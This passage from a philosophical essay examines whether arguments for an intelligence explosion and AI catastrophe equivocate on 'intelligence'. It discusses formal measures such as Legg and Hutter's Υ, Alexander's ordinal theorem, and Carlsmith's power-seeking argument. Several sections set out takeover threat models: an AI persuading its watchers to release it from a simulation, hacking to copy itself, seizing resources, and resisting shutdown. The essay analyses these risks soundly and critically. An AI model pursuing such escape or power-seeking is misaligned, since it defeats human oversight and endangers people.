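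Chalmers defended anthropocentric measures against Dennett's complaint, but he also suggested that the argument may go through on a less anthropocentric one. Υ is a good test of this suggestion, because Legg and Hutter designed it to favour no species or culture. It meets Dennett's complaint, but it gives no special weight to winning a war or curing a disease, so it loses the advantage that Chalmers claimed for anthropocentric measures. Being less anthropocentric also doesn't make it a better guide to which systems can build better ones.

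### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program that describes an environment depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the program. The choice of reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent by this measure.

Suppose only two environments matter. On one machine, the first takes 2 bits to describe and so has a weight of 1/4, and the second takes 3 bits and has a weight of 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

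| Agent | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Υ with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Υ with weights 1/8 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2375 | 0.25 |

A is more intelligent than B when measured with the first machine, but less intelligent when measured with the second. If B built A, whether the first step of an intelligence explosion has happened depends on which machine we use, even though both agents behave exactly the same.

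Legg and Hutter knew about the problem but expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They point out that switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That limit is weak protection, because a one-bit difference in each complexity was enough to reverse the ranking in the example, and a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

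Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of machine can affect scores. They construct a version of Υ that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") or to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). Agents that choose heaven score above 0.999, and the rest score below 0.001. If AIXI is built for a different machine, we can set up the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to hell. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that choose differently score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

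These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call two of their own constructions unnatural. But nobody has found a good criterion for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation turned out to have no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs, but then we have to choose the standard machine.

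So Υ is a family of measures, one for each reference machine, and a defender has to name a machine before defending any premise. Otherwise she might use scores from one machine to support the claim that each system creates a better one, and scores from another to support the claim that a high score brings impressive abilities. She would be equivocating again, and it would be harder to see because both premises would use the same symbol. The choice of machine also affects whether the premises are true, because on the version with heaven and hell, the score reflects little except an agent's first action.

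### Scores and final goals

If one formula is used for every premise, it must also work for the claim about goals. Υ looks well suited to this because it measures instrumental intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. The agent always pursues reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

But the orthogonality thesis is false when "intelligence" means Υ. Leike and Hutter remark that it is as hard to score very low as to score very high. AIXI has a "twin sister" that reasons in the same way but tries to get as *little* reward as possible, and it has the lowest Υ of any agent, lower even than an agent that acts at random. By ordinary standards the two are equally intelligent and want opposite things. An agent that cares only about counting grains of sand also scores badly in most environments, however clever it is, because it has no reason to collect rewards unless they help it count.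 An agent's Υ therefore depends partly on its final goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis requires intelligence and final goals to vary independently.

A defender could restate the thesis by moving the goal into the environment, so that it says an agent with a high Υ will probably pursue well whatever goal we describe with a reward. This version is much more plausible, and it supports the worry that people might give a very capable system a bad objective. But it assumes that the system keeps caring about the reward people have set. It doesn't address what the system would do if it wanted something else, which Bostrom's thesis was partly meant to address.

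### Whether a machine can outrank its creator

There is little evidence about whether systems with a high Υ can create systems with a higher one, but the logician Samuel Alexander has proved a theorem about a different measure. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he first questions whether ordinary numbers are suitable for scoring intelligence. If every system in a series scores at least one point more than the last, the scores must eventually exceed any given number. Alexander points out that this is a fact about numbers rather than intelligence. A master designer might create better and better machines forever, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, while all of them remain less intelligent than the designer. Chalmers's fixed minimum gain, δ, rules out this possibility through the choice of scale.

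Alexander instead uses *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1 and further ordinals. Certain computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints all of these, one after another, stands for ω, the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal on its list. To go further, you have to notice the pattern in the programs you have written and find a way to go beyond it, so Alexander argues that naming large ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise. He defines a machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program.

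Now suppose that a machine X creates a machine Y. Both are *truthful*, meaning that everything they know is true, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The theorem says that X is more intelligent than Y. The proof is short:

1. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program, P, that prints every ordinal program that Y would ever come up with.
2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints stands for an ordinal, so P stands for one too.
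3. The ordinal for P is greater than every ordinal on Y's list.
4. So X knows a program for an ordinal beyond everything Y knows.

X doesn't have to run Y, which might take far too long. It only has to reason about Y's code.

Under these conditions, the first half of Chalmers's self-amplification premise, that we can create something with more G than we have, is false. The other half doesn't make sense, because strict tracking compares ratios and infinite ordinals don't have ratios in the usual way. Alexander presents the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion but doesn't claim that it rules one out.

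He has a further argument for readers who reject his measure, and it doesn't use the concept of intelligence. A descending series of ordinals always comes to an end, so there can't be an infinite series of machines in which each creates the next, knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. But an explosion doesn't need infinitely many generations. In the earlier example, a 100-fold rise in programming ability took 49 generations, and a descending series of ordinals can have 49 members. Readers who reject the measure can therefore accept this result and still expect an explosion.

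Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, describes a way round the theorem. Two machines could each write part of a third and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the proof wouldn't apply, and if they trust each other they can both trust the third machine. He compares this with a principle Darwin defended, that no line of organisms can fertilise itself for ever without an occasional cross with another individual. But if a single machine created both parents and could work out their child's code and truthfulness, the child would still rank below that machine.

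The theorem's other conditions are also demanding. The developers of today's language models have the complete code, but they don't know that the models never assert anything false.

Even where the conditions hold, the measure leaves out most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Alexander assumes that a machine knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and has unlimited time to work it out. If a new machine can find a proof in a minute that would take its creator a million years, their ordinals don't reflect the difference. He accepts that later machines may be faster and better at solving problems while their knowledge, in his sense, shrinks.

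### Proving something about something else

Alexander's proof uses one precise measure of intelligence throughout. Someone could equivocate only afterwards, by taking his conclusion, "a machine can't create a more intelligent machine", to mean that AI systems can't build systems better than themselves at science or engineering. Alexander doesn't rely on this step alone. He suggests that readers who doubt the measure look at his second result, and he compares the measure to IQ, which also puts people in a single order although intelligence probably has no single order.

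Bringsjord's claim that ordinary AI can never create a system of a higher computational class can be misunderstood in the same way, since it doesn't rule out superintelligence within one class. He also argued that humans already belong to a higher class than any computer, in which case AI could never reach even our level. Chalmers finds no argument for this claim in Bringsjord's commentary, and he thinks Bringsjord's arguments elsewhere, which rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, fail. He adds that if human brains use a natural process that no computer can imitate, engineers might be able to use the same process in an artificial system.

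Both cases show why Chalmers insisted that a measure fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence. If we use a formula that departs from those judgments, we might prove that AI++ is impossible, or inevitable, without learning whether to worry.

### Tests that people can actually run

Because nobody can calculate Υ, a defender might prefer a measure that gives each system a score today. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments, with a computable substitute for K that also counts how long a program takes to run. They review some simpler tests as well:

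| Measure | What determines the score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Υ | Reward in every computable environment, with simple ones weighted more | Speed and the cost of computing |
| C-Test | Answers to letter-sequence puzzles of known complexity | Acting in an environment and learning from the results |
| Text compression | How far a program can compress a fixed body of text, such as 100 megabytes of Wikipedia | Everyday skill at dealing with the world |
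| Warren D. Smith's test | Total score over time on problems that computers can solve reasonably quickly | Harder problems, and any rule for which problems to include |

An easy question in the C-Test is what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A harder one is what follows c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d). Legg and Hutter find people's results on the test intuitively reasonable, but warn that a computer is quite different from a human test-taker. A machine might do respectably on an IQ test because programmers had given it a special method for each kind of question, and be next to useless at anything else.

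Any of these scores could replace "intelligence" throughout the argument and leave it valid, but the premises would be poorly supported. Predicting the next letter or compressing text well is weak evidence that a system can build a better system. Legg and Hutter say it isn't clear that a powerful text compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

In 2019, François Chollet proposed a more recent test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than what it can already do (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard 2025, *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*). ARC is a better candidate for G than a score for letter puzzles, since a system that learns quickly might learn to design AI. But Toby Walsh's objection applies here too, because learning skills efficiently is a different ability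 from making a successor that learns even more efficiently.

Legg and Hutter notice a related ambiguity in how people talk about children. A young child learns fast but can do little, so she is more intelligent than an adult if intelligence is the ability to learn and less intelligent if it is the ability to perform. Υ combines both abilities, because an agent that learns quickly starts collecting rewards earlier. Someone equivocates in the same way about AI if they show that each new system performs better on a fixed set of tasks and conclude that each learns better.

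Using a practical test as a stand-in for Υ is also risky. If someone cites ARC scores as evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent, but relies on a theorem about AIXI to argue that a maximally intelligent system would be very powerful, her two claims are about different measures. By Stoneham's standard she is equivocating, unless she can show that ARC scores and Υ rise and fall together.

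### One capacity or many?

Someone who chooses a single formula usually believes there is a single thing to measure. Oldenburg and colleagues call this view *intelligence realism* and use Legg and Hutter's Υ as an example. Υ adds up an agent's rewards in different environments, so Legg and Hutter have to assume that success in one is comparable with success in another. *Intelligence pluralists*, by contrast, think there are many kinds of intelligence, each adapted to its own setting, and that no universal standard can rank them.

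Desert ants navigate home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where animals do better by using landmarks. Realists say that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, planning a path. Pluralists answer that "planning a path" is a description that human observers impose, and that ants and people face different problems because they are different agents in different environments. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

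This disagreement affects how people interpret the evidence about AI. When larger models do steadily better at many tasks, realists take it as a sign that the models are approaching a universal form of intelligence, while pluralists think developers are optimising for particular benchmarks. The data alone are not enough to show which is right, so a defender needs a further argument for using one score.

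She could stipulate Υ as her definition without being a realist, since a definition needs no theory of what intelligence is, but a pluralist would reply that ranking humans, ants and chess programs on that scale is uninformative. The restatement in terms of G and H is less vulnerable to this reply, just as it was less vulnerable to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale. But it still compares our programming ability with a machine's, and a strict pluralist would reject comparisons between such different systems. Starting the series with the first AI system of a given kind, and comparing it only with successors of the same kind, would avoid this objection. Oldenburg and colleagues treat realism and pluralism as ends of a spectrum, so most researchers probably hold a less strict view than either. People in the middle accept that one system can be more intelligent than another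 *at a particular task*, which is all that a premise about programming ability requires.

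## Whether the restated argument still supports catastrophic risk

The original explosion argument concluded that there would be superintelligence, while the restated one concludes that there would be systems that far exceed us in G and in each capacity H that G loosely tracks. Anyone who expects a catastrophe because of the restated argument still has to show that such a system would have the dangerous capacities, that it could have harmful goals, and that its skills would give it power over the world.

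### What the new conclusion leaves out

The original conclusion, "There will be superintelligence", covered everything people do with their minds, but the restated one covers only G and the capacities for which a defender has supported the correlation premise. The defender also can no longer rank whole minds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that without a linear order of minds, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". She can still say that a machine is to us as we are to mice, but only in programming or some other named skill.

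Most of this loss of generality doesn't weaken an argument about danger, since a system that is superhuman at only a few things could still cause a disaster. But the original argument did rely on generality when it claimed that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. The restated claim is that it is hard to control something that outdoes us at the skills that decide who is in control. That is at least as plausible, but a defender has to name the skills. A superintelligence in the original sense might also defeat us by a method nobody has thought of. The restated argument gives less support to warnings of this kind, because nobody can defend a correlation premise about a capacity that nobody has named.

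Later in the same paper, Chalmers relies on the general notion. He considers a "leakproof singularity", in which people create AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. He thinks this would fail against an AI++ that wanted to get out, because it could use its knowledge of human psychology to work out what to say to get us to release it. But if only programming ability had exploded, and the system understood people no better than we do, it would have no special talent for persuading us. It might instead find a flaw in the software that runs the simulation, but that is a different capacity, so the argument would need a different premise.

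It is more useful to divide the ability to take over the world into skills that people can test than to treat it as a single capacity. Chalmers lists it among the capacities we care about, so a defender could choose it as H and be nearly finished. But the premise would then be that a high enough level of programming ability guarantees any given level of ability to take over the world. That premise contains everything in dispute, and nobody has direct evidence for it.

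### Five capacities and how they combine

To take control from people who resisted, an AI system would probably have to do several things, including planning over a long period while its opponents reacted. It might also hack into computers to copy itself or seize equipment, persuade people to help it, design weapons, and acquire money, chips and electricity. Surveys of the risk contain similar lists. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, mentions misinformation campaigns, new military technologies and profits from the stock market.

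Suppose, for illustration, that the five correlation premises are independent and that each has a probability of 0.8. That is, there is an 80% chance that a high enough G would bring a dangerous level of planning ability, an 80% chance that it would bring a dangerous level of hacking ability, and so on. If a takeover requires all five abilities, the chance that a high enough G would bring them is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or more than 0.99, because the argument fails only if all five premises fail. Other requirements give chances between these two. The last column shows the results if each premise has a probability of only 0.3.

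| What a takeover requires | Each premise at 0.8 | Each premise at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five capacities | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| At least three of them | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Planning and at least one other | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Any one of them | Above 0.99 | 0.83 |

Two people who agree about every correlation premise can therefore still disagree enormously about the danger. Neither extreme is very plausible. A brilliant weapon designer that makes no plans is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who do. Requiring all five is too strict, because the capacities can substitute for one another. A good hacker can steal money, and someone with money can hire persuaders. The row that requires planning and one other capacity seems closest to the truth, though it may be too generous to the argument if a single extra skill is not enough. (These figures concern only whether the capacities arise. They aren't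 probabilities of catastrophe.)

Independence is doubtful, because it means that learning that G tracks hacking would tell us nothing about whether it tracks persuasion. In what Epoch AI's essay on benchmarks calls the deep world, one underlying ability governs all five capacities. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately. If the two worlds are equally likely, and each capacity is certain to follow G in the deep world but has a 0.6 probability of doing so in the contingent world, every premise still has an overall probability of 0.8. The chance of getting all five capacities, however, rises from 0.33 to 0.54, while the chance of getting at least one falls slightly, to 0.995. If the five always came or failed together, both chances would be 0.8, however many a takeover required.

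The dependence can also be negative, since a company that uses its limited computing on coding exercises has less left for everything else. The five should have different probabilities, because hacking is much closer to programming than persuasion or weapon design is.

### Goals, one capacity at a time

The orthogonality thesis also contains the word "intelligence", so it needs restating too. For a given capacity H, it becomes the claim that more or less any level of H can be combined with more or less any final goal. This is hard to deny for hacking, since thieves, spies and security testers use the same skill. Persuasion is a slightly harder case, because it requires some understanding of what people care about, but confidence tricksters have that understanding without caring about the same things. None of the five capacities includes judging which goals are worth having, so the restated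 thesis avoids Müller and Cannon's original complaint that the thesis holds only for skill at finding means.

The orthogonality thesis could hold for each skill on the list without holding for all of them together, just as a patient may be able to take either of two medicines safely but not both. Any goal might be compatible with great skill at hacking, and any goal with great skill at planning, while some goals are incompatible with great skill at everything on the list. The risk argument needs the thesis to hold for all the skills combined in a single system.

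Their objection then becomes another correlation claim, that once G rises far enough to bring planning, hacking and persuasion, it also brings the ability and the disposition to revise harmful goals. Chalmers describes a Kantian version, in which a fully rational system would be fully moral and intelligence goes along with rationality, so an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion along with it". He sympathizes more with Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational agent could have any values at all. He also notes that the rationality Kant had in mind may already include morality, in which case it need not rise with intelligence.

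Put this way, the objection must meet the same standard of evidence as the argument it attacks. A defender of the argument who says that general training improves hacking and persuasion without being aimed at them has to explain why it wouldn't also improve moral reflection. Likewise, a critic who doubts that persuasion would improve along with programming can't assume that moral reflection would.

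The claim also combines an ability with a disposition. The ability to reflect on goals resembles other cognitive abilities and may well rise with them. The disposition to act on the result is not an ability, and in the restated argument it belongs under manifestation, the question of whether systems use the capacities they have. Even excellent evidence that G tracks moral reasoning would not rule out the possibility Dung raised, that a system could reason well about ethics without caring about the answer.

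Timing is also a problem for the critic, because loose tracking only guarantees that a capacity arrives eventually. Take the earlier series, which starts at 100 and rises by 10% a generation. Suppose that hacking and persuasion become dangerous at a G of 500, and that reliable goal revision arrives at 5,000. The 17th generation is then the first dangerous one, and the 42nd is the first that can reliably revise its goals. Any of the 25 dangerous generations before the 42nd could cause a catastrophe. Goal revision might instead arrive before the dangerous capacities, but the critic would have to give a reason to expect that.

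Revision also has to leave a system with goals that include our survival. Dropping goals like killing people isn't enough because, as Chalmers points out, if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run.

Bales and colleagues answer the original objection by pointing to people who combined general intelligence with dangerous goals. This is a good reply to the claim that reflection always corrects such goals, but it gives little evidence about how often reflection would do so in systems far more intelligent than us. Bales and colleagues also cite a point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that counts against both sides. The danger depends on the goals AI systems will have, which will depend on what their developers want and how they train them. If nearly every goal were compatible with great skill at planning,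 but training produced mostly benign goals, orthogonality would be true but of little importance.

Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They insist only that this AI would not be general superintelligence or the result of a singularity. That qualification matters less once the argument is restated without the word "intelligence". A system with superhuman planning and hacking abilities and no inclination to revise its goals is the kind they concede could be dangerous, and an explosion in G would be one way to get it. Their remaining objection is a doubt about whether a system could plan that broadly without reflecting on its goals.

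### From cognitive skill to power over the world

A system with all five capacities and a harmful goal may still be unable to do anything. The same program has no power on a disconnected computer and a great deal of power if a bank lets it approve payments. G and H depend only on the system, but power over the world also depends on circumstances, so G can only track the power a system would have in given circumstances. Chalmers's pessimism about leakproof simulations is in effect the claim that a skilled enough system could escape in almost any circumstances in which we can observe it.

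François Chollet, who later devised the ARC test, objected to this step in a 2017 essay. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which holds that intelligence is "situational", that our environment rather than our brain is the current bottleneck, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in our civilisation. According to AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he also complained that the idea of an intelligence explosion uses an implicit definition of intelligence. These objections can be turned into a charge of equivocation, namely that people first use "intelligence" for something a brain or program has by itself, and then credit it with achievements that also took libraries, factories and millions of other people.

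Some of the evidence supports Chollet. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the popular argument that the fate of chimpanzees depends on us because we are more intelligent than they are as suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on them. A single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But Carlsmith also gives the best answer to Chollet, which is that non-human agents can form groups and can use and invent technology too. If most of our intelligence is in our civilisation, an AI system can draw on it as we do, because books and software are as available to the system as to a person.

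In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky writes that he would now discuss "capability gain", or how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimisation. This improves the question by making resources an explicit part of it. But it doesn't remove the bottleneck that concerned Chollet, because a system that has designed a new chip still has to wait for someone to build it.

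The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the same point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as "a separate species". The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes their diagram of the view they reject, in which more capable models become more powerful almost automatically, and control is lost unless people find a way to keep it. They don't accept the step from capability to power. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they think that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence becomes incoherent once capability is separated from power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, quotes them calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

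They also expect the step to be slow. A review on the law site Jotwell illustrates their three stages. Making a better language model is an invention, using it to build a better tool for legal research is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They think a catastrophe would first require much more innovation and diffusion, which depend on people and can't go much faster than people do.

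Their complaint about the word is right, and the restated argument already accommodates it because it never treats a high H as power. Their account of diffusion is less reassuring, because diffusion is one way AI systems could get power. Bales and colleagues point out that humans might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as a military might hand over control of its drones. Slow diffusion would delay this and give people time to notice problems, but it wouldn't limit how much power they eventually hand over. A system that is good enough at hacking could also get power before anyone adopts it. Whether monitoring and restricted access would stop it depends on how far its skills exceed those of the defenders, who may have AI systems of their own.

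The world may also limit one of the five capacities, the ability to plan. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an argument by Lawrence that uncertainty accumulates so fast in forecasting that, beyond a certain time, more computing power no longer helps. If so, G loosely tracks the ability to plan only up to some horizon. This would rule out an AI that foresees the next thirty years in detail, but a takeover doesn't require such foresight, since generals win wars without knowing the future by reacting faster and better than the other side.

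### Arguments that never relied on the word

Some arguments for catastrophic risk make do with neither superintelligence nor an explosion. Carlsmith's is the most detailed. He uses "intelligence" loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. His argument concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. He calls these APS systems, and argues that by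 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but are still attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
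6. This will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith judges the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the premises don't need to be independent. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole argument at about 5%, and in May 2022 at more than 10%. He gave the first premise about 65%, so the 5% figure implies a probability of about 8% that the other five all hold if the first is true.

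His first premise requires only systems somewhat better than the best humans at certain tasks, which is a far lower bar than the one loose tracking sets. But his second premise relies on something like the correlation premise, because advanced capability might come without planning or strategic awareness. He accepts that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require either, but he gives three reasons to expect them anyway: they are useful, they may result from the most efficient ways of developing capable systems, and they may be by-products of sophistication. The third reason would hold in the deep world, but even in the contingent world, developers would add these properties deliberately because they are useful.

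Strategic awareness also helps explain why AlphaGo threatens nobody. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, but it isn't strategically aware because its models cover only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Müller and Cannon treated the ability to look beyond the game as part of a general intelligence that should also question its goals. Carlsmith's definition separates the two abilities, requiring the wider view but not the questioning of goals. Whether a system can have one without the other in practice remains an open question.

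The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, need only two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the kind of capabilities that it takes to threaten humanity's survival. They then list four ways in which humanity could survive, each of which defeats one of the premises. Each also corresponds to a way of resisting the argument from G and H:

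| Survival story | What happens | What it denies in the longer argument |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | That G amplifies itself, or that it tracks the dangerous capacities |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | That no defeater intervenes |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying us | That their goals would be harmful |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | That skill would turn into power |

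If any one of these holds, humanity survives, which favours the optimist. But to get the risk below 1%, an optimist who trusts all four equally has to give each about a 68% chance of holding even if all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so their estimates aren't comparable with one that stops at 2070. Their framing also places the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how we survive, whereas Thorstad places it on those who predict explosive growth. Arguing over the burden of proof can't settle much, since each side can describe its own view as the default.

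Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to build the next system. A ban would be one example, but when he discussed prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't attempt it, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built such systems first. Bales and colleagues agree that competition will probably keep any refusal local and temporary. They find little comfort in the other kind of defeater, since a disaster big enough to end technological progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself.

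Their own review arranges the case for risk around four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would lead to catastrophe and why people would deploy them. The first answer relies on instrumental convergence, and they describe disputes about it as unsettled. On the second, they say that what matters is high capability at tasks useful for gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability" rather than "superintelligence". They add that the argument assumes neither consciousness nor humanlike desires. By contrast, Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post about Chollet's essay, describes the basic fear as an AI developing some form of consciousness. Searle's objection applies to the fear described in the blog post, but not to the review's argument.

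Bales and colleagues also mention "supernumerosity", the possibility that many copies of a capable system might cooperate and use their numbers to seize power. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems in control of much of the economy and many weapons. In these scenarios no single system has to exceed us at anything, and G could stop at the human level. The case for risk then depends less on an intelligence explosion, but it needs the further premise that the systems would cooperate with one another better than with us.

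### Can "capable" and "powerful" change their meaning too?

Replacing "intelligent" with another adjective doesn't guarantee that the new one keeps a single sense. "Capable" has at least two. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids "intelligence" because it has no agreed definition, and uses "capability" for what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which is clear and measurable. But a premise like "a sufficiently capable system could escape our control" is about what a system can do outside a test, when people are trying to stop it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as mere potential, whose consequences depend on organisations and markets. Someone who supports a premise about escape with only test scores therefore equivocates on "capable".

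The word "powerful" is even more prone to equivocation. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes *power to*, the ability to bring about results, from *power over* others. When companies advertise a powerful model, they usually mean that it gives its users more power to do things. Electricity is powerful in this sense, but it has no power over anyone. The kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes requires AI systems to have power over people. Evidence that AI makes its owners more effective is therefore a reason to worry first about the owners.

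The meaning of "seek power" can also shift. Carlsmith uses "power" for whatever helps many kinds of agent to pursue many kinds of objective, so a program that requests extra memory seeks power. It may be easy to show that many systems would seek power in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they would try to subdue a government. Carlsmith guards against this shift by using separate premises for harmful power-seeking, power-seeking on a vast scale and the disempowerment of humanity, each of which needs its own support.

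A summary can blur carefully defined terms. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists Carlsmith's premises beside its own claims and puts strategic awareness next to situational awareness, the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Situational awareness may be a precondition for sophisticated power-seeking, but a system could know that it was in a test and have no idea what would follow from controlling a power station. Experiments on situational awareness therefore don't establish strategic awareness.

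Cappelen and colleagues count a system as "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten our survival. When they argue that oversight will probably fail, however, they say that "arbitrarily powerful" systems require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms. A system could meet their definition and still be far from arbitrarily powerful, and ordinarily reliable safeguards might contain it. Their argument against oversight therefore depends on systems improving well past the threshold in their definition, which is a stronger claim than their first premise. They also don't count loss of political control as an "existential risk" if people keep a good deal of personal autonomy, whereas Carlsmith's last premise treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who combines the two arguments has to choose one meaning of "risk".

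Carlsmith admits that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately sets his own low. He also defines advanced capability by the tasks that give power "in today's world", and he acknowledges that these tasks can change dramatically as society and technology change. In 2021, a system that could break into almost any computer would have had enormous power. By the time anyone deploys such a system, every bank and power station may have equally good software looking for the same flaws, and hacking might give it very little power. Or software may control so many more machines by then that hacking would give it far more.
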